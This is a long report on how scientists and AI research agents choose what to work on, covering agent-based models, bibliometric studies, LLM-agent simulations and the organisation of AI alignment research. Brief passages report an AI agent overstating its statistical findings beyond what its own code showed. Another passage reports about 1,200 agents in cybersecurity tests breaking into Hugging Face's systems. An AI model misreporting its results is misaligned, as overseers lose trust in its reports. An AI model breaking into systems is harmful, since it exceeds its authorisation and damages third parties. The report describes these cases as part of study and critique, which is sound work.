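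But "possible" may mean very little if, as the philosopher Dunja Šešelja argues, highly idealised models usually represent only logical possibilities, not real-world ones, when modellers first propose them. *What Is the Epistemic Function of Highly Idealized Agent-Based Models* adds that calling the results explanations of how something could happen does not make the models more informative, though testing their robustness could. Even so, in *Exploring Scientific Inquiry via Agent-Based Modeling*, Šešelja defends such models as valuable tools for exploring ideas.

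Models have been better at exposing gaps in arguments. Aydinonat and colleagues show that Weisberg and Muldoon's case for a mixed community can fail both where the philosophical argument is turned into published rules and where those rules are turned into a program. For instance, the argument assumes that scientists care about significance, but the agents in the program look for high patches, which is a much narrower assumption. A single counterexample can refute a general claim, even if it comes from an unrealistic model. However, the conclusion may still be true for other reasons, and the counterexample may depend on odd assumptions, such as the swarm's clairvoyance.

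Models give the least support to claims that a policy would work. *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks* (2023) criticises the design of epistemic landscapes as essentially arbitrary, which makes it hard to tell how the results apply to real situations. Policies also tend to change several things at once. Aydinonat and colleagues warn that changing one setting in a simulation often alters the effect of another, so testing assumptions one at a time can miss what happens when several fail together.

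Models can still be useful because nobody can rerun a scientific field under different rules, but researchers can simulate one with little effort to identify policies that may deserve a real trial. Even *An Agent-based Model of Citation Behavior*, which bases its settings on data, applies its conclusions only to the model's artificial world and treats its results as questions to investigate in the real one.

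## How do real scientists and teams choose what to work on?

Real scientists mostly choose topics close to their own earlier work, and they often return to topics they know. None of the simulated rules matches this behaviour closely. Small teams may act somewhat like Thoma's explorers, but the evidence depends on a measure that researchers were still arguing about in late 2026.

### Turning papers into a map

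*Scientists' bounded mobility on the epistemic landscape* (Zhang, Liu and Xia, 2023) maps computer science using the titles and abstracts of about 4.4 million papers. The program Doc2Vec turned each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for papers with similar content. Another program, UMAP, then placed the papers on a flat surface so that those with similar lists were close together. Papers from the same subfield formed clusters, which suggests that the map reflects real structure in the discipline.

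A scientist's papers, in order of publication, form a path across this map. Zhang and colleagues followed 180,339 computer scientists with at least ten papers each, using two measures:

- The jump length is the distance between one paper and the scientist's next.
- The radius of gyration is the typical distance between a scientist's papers and the centre of their path.

Suppose a scientist's four papers lie at the corners of a square with sides of length 2, and the scientist published them in order around the edge. Each of the three jumps is 2 long. Each paper is about 1.4 from the centre, so the radius of gyration is also about 1.4. The radius for the whole computer science map is 6.

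### Short steps and familiar ground

Most jumps were short, and their frequency fell exponentially with distance, so fewer than 1% would be at least five times as long as the average. Many animals searching for scattered food make long trips more often than this.

To study how scientists return to old topics, Zhang and colleagues divided the map into a grid of 20 by 20 cells. A scientist's consecutive papers fell in the same cell 24% of the time, compared with 18% when the researchers shuffled the order of each scientist's papers. According to the fitted curve, a scientist's second most visited cell received about 44% as many papers as their favourite, and the third about 27%. A scientist with ten times as many papers as another had visited only about 4.4 times as many cells.

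A simple simulation reproduced these patterns. In each step, a simulated scientist either returns to a familiar cell, favouring those visited most often, or explores a new one, favouring those nearby. This simulation fitted the data better than one that ignored distance and another that left out returns. The simulated scientists' moves don't depend on significance or on what their colleagues do, so neither hill climbing nor following is needed to explain the patterns. Real scientists may still do both, since different rules can produce similar paths.

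We can't tell from scientists' short steps which of Weisberg and Muldoon's rules is closest to real behaviour, because controls, followers and mavericks all move one patch at a time. Scientists who return to familiar cells could still be avoiding visited patches, as mavericks do. A cell contains about 11,000 papers on average, so a scientist could spend a whole career in one without ever repeating an approach.

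### Do scientists follow the crowd?

A follow-up by the same researchers, *Science as exploration in a knowledge landscape* (2024), asked what draws scientists to a new area. For physics, they built the map from 874 topic codes, placing codes close together if they often appeared on the same papers, and followed 13,720 physicists. They then tried to predict the number of moves between each pair of areas with a "gravity model":

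predicted moves ∝ (scientists in the first area × scientists in the second area) ÷ *f*(distance)

Here *f* grows with distance, so the model predicts the most movement between crowded areas that are close together. A rival "radiation model" also included the number of scientists working closer to the starting area than the destination is, as a stand-in for opportunities along the way. The gravity model predicted movement better in all six disciplines tested. The researchers conclude that crowded areas attract scientists, while possible openings between subfields do little to attract them.

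This is weak evidence of following. A crowded area would receive many moves even if physicists ignored crowding, because so many papers are there. When the researchers shuffled the order of each physicist's papers, the model's accuracy score fell by only 0.01. The model therefore seems to capture which areas physicists combine in their careers, but it provides little evidence about what attracted them. A better test would be whether scientists move into an area after colleagues have succeeded there.

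### How does unfamiliar work pay?

Scientists who ranged more widely had different careers from those who stayed close to home. Zhang and colleagues found these patterns as the radius of gyration increased:

| Outcome | Pattern |
|---|---|
| Number of papers | Rises, then levels off |
| Citations per paper | Falls, except among the narrowest scientists |
| h-index (the largest *h* for which a scientist has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each) | Highest at a medium radius |
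| Average disruption (whether later work cites a paper without its predecessors) | Rises, then levels off |

The link between a scientist's radius and their number of papers is partly automatic, because the radius tends to grow with each new paper. The sample also leaves out anyone who published fewer than ten papers, including people whose exploring ended their careers early.

A scientist can work on a wide range of topics without being original, because many others may already study them. Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2015), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, studied originality more directly. They used abstracts to build a network of known chemicals and the relationships between them, then checked whether each new publication added to the network or explored what was already there. Innovative strategies were rare, and the mix of strategies changed very little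 over time. Innovative papers were more likely to have a high impact, but on average the gain was too small to justify the risk.

The study fits Gross and Bergstrom's argument that scientists take too few risks when others judge them by their results. In UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds*, Evans suggests that funders support individual researchers instead of particular projects, so that each researcher can spread risk across several projects.

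The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025) describes a large "pivot penalty," in which scientists' new work has less impact the further they move from their past research. The evaluator praises the data but suggests other possible explanations for the penalty, such as the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer.

Researchers may be penalised for changing discipline even before their careers begin. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that applicants to doctoral programmes who were changing discipline were at a disadvantage. A recommendation from someone who published in the new discipline seemed to remove about three-quarters of that disadvantage. The applicants who changed discipline and enrolled were less likely than other students to graduate and no more likely to achieve exceptional impact,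 so there was no sign that a few great successes made up for the failures.

*Become a better you* (2021), by contrast, compared scientists' later papers with their own earlier ones and found that those who changed direction more were more likely to increase their citations. One possible reason is that scientists whose early work did badly had more reason to change direction and more room to improve. The result therefore doesn't show that a successful scientist would gain by changing direction.

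### Do small teams explore and large teams develop?

The best-known evidence on team size comes from Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, who analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. They used a disruption index, which measures whether later authors cite a paper without the work it built on:

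disruption = (*F* − *B*) ÷ (*F* + *B* + *R*)

*F* is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, *B* is the number that cite both, and *R* is the number that cite its references but not the paper. The index runs from −1, for a paper that only develops earlier work, to 1, for a paper that completely replaces it.

Suppose that six later papers cite a study but not its references, four cite both, and ten cite only the references. The study's disruption is (6 − 4) ÷ 20 = 0.10.

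The 2017 preprint *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* reports that solo authors and teams of five were equally likely to write a paper in the top 5% for citations, but the solo authors' papers were 72% more likely to be in the top 5% for disruption. Nearly two-thirds of the team-size effect remained when Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same scientist and allowed for differences in content, so differences between the people who join small and large teams don't fully explain it.

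Small teams also drew on older and less popular work, while large teams built on recent successes, including some by small teams. This resembles Thoma's explorers and extractors more than mavericks and followers, because large teams add new results near successful work instead of repeating it. A team's references are better evidence of its choices than its disruption score, which depends on what other people do after publication.

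Small size alone may not make a team disruptive, however. Among papers from 2008 to 2012 that acknowledged support from major government funders, small teams were no more disruptive than large ones. Wu and colleagues suggest this could be because reviewers are cautious or because teams commit to the plan in their proposal.

### The dispute over the disruption index

Critics argue that the index depends too much on how many references a paper has. Suppose the study in the example had cited one more well-known paper. Two of the six later papers that cited the study but none of its references also cite this extra paper, and 20 others cite only the extra paper. The study's disruption is now (4 − 6) ÷ 40 = −0.05, so it counts as developing instead of disruptive even though the science is the same. Large teams tend to cite more, so their scores may be too low.

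When Petersen and colleagues controlled for the numbers of references and citations, disruption rose slightly with team size. Lin, Li and Wu reproduced this result in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* (2025), but attributed it to counting only five years of citations. When they counted citations over more than about ten years, larger teams were again less disruptive, even with the same controls. Small teams' papers often take longer to attract attention, so a short citation window can miss their influence.

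In *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, Leibel and Bornmann (2025) tested how much the answer depended on such choices. They ran 320 versions of the analysis on 108,322 papers, mostly from the natural sciences and medicine. Larger teams were significantly less disruptive in 222 versions and significantly more disruptive in 38. Among the 60 versions that Leibel and Bornmann considered most plausible, larger teams were significantly less disruptive in 58 and significantly more disruptive in none.

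But the effect was tiny. On average, going from two authors to seven lowered disruption by about 5% of a standard deviation, compared with a gap of about 30% between a typical author and one at the 90th percentile for disruption. Leibel and Bornmann conclude that, in practice, small and large teams contribute about equally to both kinds of research.

Their analysis assumed that the index measures disruption. Huang and Xie (October 2026) challenged this assumption in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, using 47 million publications. When they randomly deleted references from multi-author papers until the lists were about as long as those in solo-authored papers, disruption rose with team size. However, random deletion can remove a paper's most important predecessor, which would make the paper look more disruptive than it is.

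Huang and Xie also proposed a new measure, which calculates a paper's disruption against each of its references separately and averages the results. The average score rose from 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. The new measure was also much better for identifying major discoveries. A Nobel Prize-winning paper outscored a randomly chosen ordinary paper 98% of the time, compared with 73% on the old measure.

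Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) replied the same month with an example in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*. In 1995, one group of physicists created a Bose–Einstein condensate, an unusual state of matter, from rubidium atoms. A second group soon did so with sodium, in work that later won a Nobel Prize. The second group's paper extended the first, and it scores −0.55 on the original index. It scores +0.61 on the new measure, which counts each minor reference as heavily as the rubidium paper.

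Weighting references by citations can change the sign of their average score. Lin and colleagues give scores for four of the sodium paper's references. The unweighted average of these scores is about +0.3, but the citation-weighted average is about −0.3. Huang and Xie also define a weighted measure, but use the unweighted one for their main results.

Lin and colleagues also show that a reference with fewer than half as many citations as the paper can never receive a negative score. A famous paper with mostly obscure references will therefore score highly almost regardless of how it relates to its main predecessor. This may help explain why the new measure identifies prizewinners so well. It may also favour large teams, whose papers receive somewhat more citations on average.

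The reply does not settle the matter either, so for now team size is a poor guide to who is exploring. Among papers with equally long reference lists, Lin and colleagues found that multi-author teams were more likely than solo authors to produce strongly developing work, but this doesn't show that small teams produce more strongly disruptive work. The two sides also used different samples of papers and disagree about whether the original index depends on the length of the reference list.

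### Why published papers cannot reveal the best untried approach

Zhang and colleagues' own rule fits the data best of all the rules. Under it, scientists stay near familiar topics, return to favourites, and occasionally go further. The control rule also has scientists take short steps and ignore their colleagues, but it moves them according to significance, which Zhang and colleagues' rule leaves out. These maps don't show how significant each area is, so they can't be used to check whether real scientists move towards significance. The shading shows only how many papers each area contains, and an area may be crowded because it is valuable, fashionable or easy to publish in.

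Citation counts could serve as a rough measure of a published paper's height on the landscape. But a paper in a crowded area has more people who might cite it, so popular areas would look higher than they are.

Failed projects rarely appear on the map. If ten scientists try a strange idea and one gets a publishable result, the map shows only that success. This can make exploration look both rarer and more successful than it is.

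Untried approaches are even harder to assess. A gap on the map might contain a major discovery, a dead end or nothing that anyone could do. A researcher could write an abstract for an imaginary project and have the software place it in the gap, but its position would show only which existing papers it resembles. No one knows the value of every approach in a real field, so no one can count the good ones that everybody missed, as a modeller can in a simulation where the value of every patch is known.

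## What do simulations with AI research agents add?

Simulations with AI research agents can replace the invented landscape with real data, and they let researchers rerun a community under different rules. The best-supported finding so far is that agents duplicate much less work when they can see what the others have done. None of the simulations has shown that a mix of mavericks and followers does better than a single type. The agents also seem to behave more alike than people do, so the results apply to human scientists only by analogy.

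### Replacing the rules with a language model

In Weisberg and Muldoon's model and its successors, a few lines of code determine where each scientist moves next. In the new simulations, each scientist is an agent that runs on a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. The program gives the agent a description of its role and situation, and the agent responds by proposing a hypothesis, running an analysis or reviewing a colleague's report.

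AI research agents can work on a real dataset, so the modeller doesn't have to decide in advance which approaches exist or how valuable each one is. An agent can also come up with an approach that nobody had listed. But because the modeller no longer knows the value of every approach, somebody has to judge each finding, and good findings that every agent missed stay unknown, as they do in a real field.

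A simulation can use language models as its agents and still have an artificial world. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific Liquidity Agents*, gave communities of 10 and 18 agents a set of 510 problems that the agents could "solve" without doing any research. The communities published 68 and 274 papers, and no recorded replication succeeded. A formula in the program decides whether a replication succeeds, so this result may reflect the formula more than anything about science.

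### Sixteen agents search cancer data

*Hypothesis Hunting with Evolving Networks of Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Liu, Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues, 2025) takes its definition of a landscape from Weisberg and Muldoon, but adds that agents can't see the value of an approach directly. Their perceived landscape depends on earlier findings, the community's standards, and whose work they pay attention to. A finding loses perceived value once everybody knows it, even if its true value stays the same.

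The 16 agents all ran on the language model GPT-4o, with different instructions. Each agent had fixed attitudes, such as whether it preferred exploring new ideas or refining old ones, and whether it worked alone or with others. It also had a field of expertise, which it updated as its research developed. The data covered gene activity, protein levels and survival in patients with kidney cancer, pancreatic cancer or a type of lymphoma. The agents were told to find something novel, well supported and significant, but were not given a research question.

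Each of the 40 rounds had three steps:

1. Every agent led a project. It could search the scientific literature and the community's own archive, run code, and invite other agents to collaborate.
2. Two other agents reviewed each report without knowing who wrote it. They scored its support, soundness, significance and originality.
3. A separate agent compared related reports in groups of four. The best half of all reports entered the archive, where later projects could build on them.

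For comparison, Liu and colleagues ran agents with the same settings and computing budget but without the archive or the directory of colleagues. Almost half of these isolated agents' findings overlapped substantially, so the researchers had to filter out duplicates to get 25 distinct ones. The connected community's top 25 findings contained no duplicates and involved a wider range of genes. An expert in computational drug discovery also rated these findings more novel and higher in quality.

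The isolated agents apparently kept their different attitudes, but they still converged on a few ideas. In Alexander and colleagues' terms, they had cognitive diversity without epistemic coordination. Liu and colleagues varied the agents to prevent such convergence, but they did not test a connected community of identical agents. Their comparison therefore supports connecting agents but does not show whether the agents also need to differ. It also relies on a single expert's ratings.

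One of the featured findings shows how easily errors can get through. An agent proposed three genes as treatment targets in kidney cancer because of their role in ferroptosis, a form of cell death that depends on iron. Encouragingly, a study that appeared after GPT-4o's training data ended linked one of these genes to ferroptosis in kidney cancer. But the agent claimed that all three genes correlate significantly with survival, which the output of its own code doesn't support. The only significant results for these genes belong to another variable, which is itself a measure of survival time. The agent also reasoned in a circle by choosing genes known for their role in ferroptosis and then counting their association with ferroptosis as evidence. The reviewing agents could read the code but not run it, and the final review ranked the agent's report first of four and praised its "robust evidence".

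### Ten years of simulated careers

*Science Utopia?* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates careers instead of discoveries. One language model, Qwen3-32B, plays every researcher, reviewer and funder. Researchers choose among 53 directions in computer science. They pick a real paper from the matching year, between 2016 and 2025, and submit it as their own. Three reviewers score it from its title, abstract and topics, and each conference normally accepts the best-scoring 30%. Research costs money, and researchers who run out of it leave.

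Each researcher follows one of three strategies. Explorers move far from their own earlier work, cautious explorers often try new topics close to it, and exploiters mostly continue what they were doing. Thoma's explorers keep away from other people's work, but an explorer in this simulation may well move into a crowded area.

| Strategy | Acceptance rate | Chance of a paper in the top tenth for citations | Still active in year 10 |
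|---|---|---|---|
| Explorers | 29.8% | 62% | 41% |
| Cautious explorers | 37.2% | 84% | about 53% |
| Exploiters | 39.2% | 81% | about 53% |

Reviewers did not know who had submitted a paper, so they can't have penalised explorers for leaving their own field. The explorers' lower acceptance rate must come from their own choices, such as which papers they picked and where they sent them. Because the papers' real authors had already done the research, the simulation also leaves out a major risk of changing field, which is that a newcomer may do the research badly.

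Jin and colleagues then varied the proportions of the three strategies. They created ten matched sets of worlds, each with one world where three in five researchers were explorers, one where three in five were cautious explorers, and one where four in five were exploiters. They measured how evenly researchers spread over the topics:

topic spread = −(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + … + *p*₅₃ log *p*₅₃) ÷ log 53

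Here each *p* is the share of that year's choices that went to one direction. The measure is 0 if everybody chooses the same direction and 1 if all 53 are equally popular. An even spread over ten directions would score 0.58.

Worlds with mostly cautious explorers scored 0.11 higher than worlds with mostly exploiters, which is equivalent to spreading evenly over about 55% more topics. They also ended with 8.5 more active directions on average. Their average lead over worlds with mostly explorers was much smaller, at about 0.017, equivalent to about 7% more topics. The 0.156 that Jin and colleagues report for this lead is a total over the whole simulation.

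Worlds with mostly explorers started with the widest spread but lost that spread as explorers ran out of money. Jin and colleagues conclude that policies to encourage exploration should also help explorers stay in research. Their conclusion resembles Sakamoto's argument for small equal grants, and both depend on the assumption that researchers without money soon leave.

The experiment doesn't settle whether a mixed community beats a uniform one, because every world contained at least two strategies. It also measures only the range of topics. A community that resubmits existing papers can't discover anything, so nobody can tell whether a wider range would have led to better science.

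### Institutions for AI researchers

In *A Society of Researchers*, Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026) use AI agents to do real research and ask how to organise them. They argue that a large population of agents will organise itself if its designers don't organise it. Their example is from July 2026, when about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests set up a message board, divided the work among themselves and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

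Their alternative copies the institutions of human science. A few hundred lead researchers, all AI agents, belong to labs that compete for computing time. Some are mavericks who propose risky work, some are followers who extend promising results, and some are skeptics who try to replicate or refute what others have found. These mavericks are closer to Heesen's impact-seekers than to Weisberg and Muldoon's mavericks, because their role is to take risks.

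A human "mayor" sets the budget and issues calls for proposals but assigns no tasks. Each lead researcher in an invited lab can apply, or decline and explain why. Three AI judges score each proposal, one for its method, one for its value and one for its boldness. The winners then direct groups of around a hundred agents, bringing the total population to about ten thousand.

In the first few calls, labs submitted around 150 proposals and won a few tens of grants. The mayor asked for improvements to the initial training of language models without naming a technique. The labs' work converged on growing a large model from a smaller trained one instead of starting from scratch. One lab measured a small gain but could not say whether the computing used to train the small model should count. Another lab, with no stake in that result, won funding to rebuild the experiment with this computing included.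 It found that growing a model achieved the same quality with about 30% less computing. Other labs that tested the claim did not all agree, and the question remains open.

This trial shows that the institutions can run with little human involvement and will pay for checks on earlier results. Asaria and colleagues have not yet tested whether the institutions produce better research than a central planner or a crowd of unorganised agents, nor have they varied the proportions of mavericks and followers, though they designed the system to allow both.

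The early results also don't show clearly how much the mavericks widened the search. The mayor wrote later calls in response to the labs' papers, and this could have narrowed the research whatever the mix of roles. The boldness judge scored proposals about 12 points out of 100 lower than the other judges did, either because few proposals were bold or because the judge was too strict.

### Do the agents think alike?

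A community of agents may be less varied than its list of roles suggests. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026) placed 16 agents on a 101-by-101 grid, the same size as Weisberg and Muldoon's. Each agent chose one point per round for 15 rounds and could see the choices and scores of three neighbours. An agent's first choice was the exact centre of the grid in 7,677 of 7,680 cases.

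Adding a one-sentence instruction to start at a random point raised the agents' average score by 9.4 points out of 100. Changing the network that connected them changed the score by less than 3 points. A language model's habit of starting in the middle is harder to trace than the wrong symbol in Weisberg and Muldoon's follower rule, because no line of code specifies it.

The agents also copied their neighbours more than people did in an earlier experiment with the same kind of task. They chose a point close to a neighbour's last choice 77% of the time (86% with random starts), compared with 54% for people. By the last round, the agents were typically 2 or 3 steps apart, while people were still about 10 steps apart.

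Copying was not harmful in itself, since two conventional search programs copied about 75% of the time, bunched together just as closely, and still scored higher than the language-model agents. But among the language-model agents with the default start, copying more was only weakly correlated with earning more (0.25, against 0.69 for people). He and colleagues tested only one language model, so others may behave differently.

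Using several different language models may not make ideas much more diverse. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models from four developers to propose new hypotheses that would extend published papers. In materials science, ten hypotheses from one model amounted to about 2.9 distinct ideas, compared with 3.6 for ten hypotheses from ten different models. In biology, the number rose from 2.6 to 3.1. The study had no human comparison, and some of the similarity must come from the models being given the same paper.

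In *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building*, Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues (2026) asked 25 language models and 73 human researchers to predict which features of academic papers go with discussion of racial or gender inequality. For racial inequality, the average individual scores were almost the same, at 0.42 for the models and 0.41 for the humans, where 1 is perfect. Combining the predictions within each group raised the models' score to 0.48 and the humans' to 0.58. The human theories were more varied, so their errors cancelled out better. But when participants had to predict how pairs of features work together, the models' combined predictions scored higher, though the difference was not statistically significant.

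Designers can steer agents toward different approaches. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026), agents receive instructions to list assumptions that everyone relies on and to challenge some of them. Agents can also build on one another's work without all adopting the same strategies. In *CORAL* (2026), four agents tried to speed up a piece of software. Attempts that started from another agent's work led to an improvement 17% of the time, compared with 9% for all attempts, and more than half of each agent's strategies remained distinct. The agents may have chosen the most promising work to build on, so the higher rate doesn't prove that sharing caused the improvement.

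### Can simulated reviewers recognise new ideas?

In all three simulated communities, AI reviewers help decide which work succeeds. If they favour work that resembles familiar papers, mavericks will look less valuable than they are. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), AI reviewers scored AI-written papers above human-written ones on the same topics, a preference human reviewers did not share. The AI reviewers also repeatedly gave low scores to some human-written papers that people considered valuable.

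The evidence is mixed. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews in which differences in quality explained the apparent preference for AI-written papers. It argues that the deeper problem is weak judgement, because reviewers who can't tell good work from bad will reward low-effort work that suits their criteria, whoever wrote it. Boudreau and colleagues found in their grant experiment that human reviewers have trouble with novelty too. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) reports that AI feedback overlaps with human reviews about as much as human reviews overlap with one another.

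A simulation could therefore reproduce a real weakness of peer review but overstate or understate it. In *Hypothesis Hunting*, the expert's ratings provide a partial check, since the expert also gave the highest ratings to the findings that the AI reviewers scored highest. Jin and colleagues' acceptance rates have no such check.

### From AI agents to human scientists

A simulation may match aggregate human data for the wrong reasons. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) found that agents could reproduce a pattern in the behaviour of human groups without behaving like the individuals in them. Such a model might predict a trend but mislead a funder about the effects of a new rule. A lack of variety among agents makes this problem worse for questions about mavericks, who are by definition unusual. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) reports that most studies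 of this variety find that language-model agents vary less in their behaviour than people do.

*Too Human to Model* (2025) raises the more basic objection that these agents are too detailed to serve as a simple model and too artificial to explain real people. Thoma could say exactly why her extractors bunched together, because she wrote their rule. When a language model plays an explorer, its choices reflect its instructions, its training data and how its developers trained it to respond, and these influences are hard to separate.

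The objection matters less when the aim is to organise AI researchers, because the study is then about the agents themselves and not about anyone they stand in for. The remaining difficulty is that the models keep changing. Liu and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o from 2024, and Jin and colleagues used a fairly small model from 2025. Stronger models might make fewer statistical mistakes but could still have the same habits as one another, so each new generation needs to be tested separately.

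## Are independent alignment researchers mavericks and lab teams followers?

AI alignment researchers look for ways to make AI systems do what people intend. Their work ranges from mathematical theories of how intelligent agents make decisions to experiments on commercial language models.

The labels "maverick" and "follower" fit this field poorly. Many independent researchers enter it through programmes that pair them with a mentor, and they often take up topics that companies and nonprofits have already made popular. Lab teams have started some research directions and taken up others from small nonprofits. Both groups often resemble Thoma's extractors, who look for new approaches close to ones that have gone well. Nobody seems to have measured how either group chooses its approaches, so this judgement rests on examples.

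### Who works on alignment, and who pays them?

There is no exact count of alignment researchers, partly because people disagree about whom to include. A tally of organisations in September 2025 came to about 620 full-time staff in technical AI safety, a slightly wider field. Roughly 90 worked at the companies that build leading models, 130 in university groups and 50 at the British government's AI Security Institute. Most of the rest worked at nonprofits, start-ups and training programmes. The tally probably missed many academics who don't call their work AI safety. It also left out nearly everyone on an individual grant, for whom there seems to be no reliable figure.

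Estimates for the companies vary widely. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, compares their investment in safety roles to a rounding error. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, she counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. About 200 of them were at OpenAI, where the 2025 tally had found only 15 technical researchers. Six months of hiring is unlikely to explain the gap. The higher figure probably includes many people who prevent misuse or write policies for existing products.

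The companies pay their own teams. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that money for alignment research elsewhere comes from a small circle of donors, because American federal agencies have shown little interest in the field. The largest donor, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to nonprofits, universities and individual researchers working on advanced AI. An independent researcher may therefore have no employer but still depend on the same few grantmakers as other researchers outside the companies.

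### From theory to existing models

In 2022 theorists still produced the largest share of the field's writing. Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, mapped it with the same kind of software that Zhang and colleagues used for computer science. They combined preprints with posts from the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers publish and discuss their work, and had a program sort the texts into five clusters. The largest, with 988 of the 3,201 texts, was "alignment foundations", which covers research that tries to clarify the field's basic concepts. It was also the oldest cluster, and a few people wrote much of it. Forum posts usually had fewer than five authors, while a few preprints had more than 60.

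By 2025 far more people were working on the behaviour of existing models. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* divides the field into agendas, which are groups of projects with similar methods or aims, and estimates how many people work on each. These are some of its estimates:

| Agenda | What researchers do | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | Adjust models' behaviour, mainly through training | over 500 |
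| Reverse engineering | Work out which parts of a network perform which computations | 100–200 |
| Sparse coding | Break a network's activity down into recognisable concepts | 50–100 |
| Emergent misalignment | Study why training a model to do one bad thing can make it behave badly in general | 10–50 |
| AI control | Get useful work safely from a model that may be trying to cause harm | 5–50 |
| "Neglected approaches" | Look for promising ideas that others have overlooked | 15 |
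| Hyperstition studies | Study how stories about AI in the training data affect models' behaviour | 1–10 |

The estimates are rough because the reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry. According to its *Methodology*, the review covers about 70 agendas but mostly captures work that is easy to write a paper about. It is therefore most likely to miss lone researchers with strange, half-formed ideas.

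### Do independents look for untried approaches?

A maverick, in Weisberg and Muldoon's sense, prefers approaches that nobody has tried. Working alone or distrusting AI companies does not make somebody a maverick. Neither does working on an unfashionable topic, because an approach in the model still counts as tried after everyone has left it. An independent researcher who joined alignment foundations in 2022 was entering the field's oldest and largest cluster, but could still have tried something new within it.

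Newcomers have practical reasons to stay close to existing work. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists programmes for people outside the usual academic and company careers, each offering funding or free places along with a fixed group of participants, a curriculum or mentors. MATS, one of the best known, pairs early-career researchers with mentors. Its applications have risen about twentyfold in three years, and Transformer reports that it is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. Even if these programmes don't dictate topics, the competition for places gives applicants good reason to propose projects that a mentor already understands and can supervise.

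The rush into mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain how neural networks work internally, suggests that newcomers respond to such pressures. Transformer quotes a 2024 paper by Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who joke that students need advisers, funders need people to fund, and "there is free pizza". Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, attributes the surge to the views of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers associated with them. Hendrycks thinks the approach is misguided and advises xAI, a rival of Anthropic, and his explanation doesn't establish why individual researchers chose the topic.

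Some newcomers seem to behave like Weisberg and Muldoon's controls, who ignore other people's work, rather than like mavericks or followers. Researchers in natural language processing, an older academic field that studies language with computers, complain that interpretability trainees keep rediscovering existing methods. The trainees may believe they are trying something new, since they rarely take part in the conferences where the earlier work appeared.

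*Big Picture AI Safety* reports on interviews with 17 AI safety experts in 2023 and early 2024. When asked what mistakes the community had made, they most often named problems such as insularity and too little independent thought. There was no consensus, however, and some thought the field relied too heavily on theory.

In Arb Research's list, the agenda that most clearly matches the maverick rule is "neglected approaches", whose stated purpose is to find good ideas that others have missed. A team of about 15 works on it at AE Studio, which pays for the work itself. They are neither independent researchers living on grants nor employees of a company that builds leading AI models. Much of the field also belongs to neither group, including the staff of nonprofits such as Redwood Research and Apollo Research.

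### Do lab teams only build on other people's work?

Lab teams can try things that outsiders cannot. Training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips, and only the developer can see everything inside a model it keeps private. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers published a method called circuit tracing, which diagrams the steps a model takes to reach an answer, and used it on one of the company's models. Tools for circuit tracing then became freely available, so outsiders could build on the lab team's exploration by applying the method to other models.

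In other cases, the work began outside the labs and the labs took it up later. Redwood Research developed the idea of AI control, and Arb Research now lists Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic among those working on it. The idea of emergent misalignment came from a paper by Jan Betley and colleagues, several of them at Truthful AI, a small nonprofit. Within months, OpenAI researchers were looking inside a model for the cause of the misalignment.

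Lab teams also vary too much to share one label. Anthropic has about a dozen safety teams, working on topics from interpretability to the welfare of AI systems. OpenAI has published no overall alignment agenda, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that researchers are "going to work on what they're going to work on". Employees of Google DeepMind and Anthropic have even worked on hyperstition studies, one of the smallest agendas on Arb Research's list.

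Employment at an AI company does limit what people explore, mostly for reasons other than following. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff reviewed papers for unflattering implications, and that researchers avoided projects they did not expect to be able to publish. Access to models is also uneven, and some company researchers say they have little more than academics do. Managers can change a team's direction by reorganising it. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that OpenAI merged its safety and research groups under one vice-president in July 2026. The merger might give safety researchers better access to new models, or leave them less free to choose topics that don't help the company's products.

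### The rise of sparse autoencoders

The history of one research tool shows how both groups behave when a topic becomes popular and then disappoints. A language model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers, and each number usually plays a part in many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network that tries to rewrite such a list as a combination of a few recognisable concepts, called features:

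features = max(0, *W* × activity + *b*)

rebuilt activity = *V* × features + *c*

Here *W*, *V*, *b* and *c* are numbers that the autoencoder learns. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

(activity − rebuilt activity)² + *λ* × (sum of the features)

The first part is small if the features preserve the original information. The second part penalises the autoencoder for using many features at once, and *λ* sets the size of the penalty.

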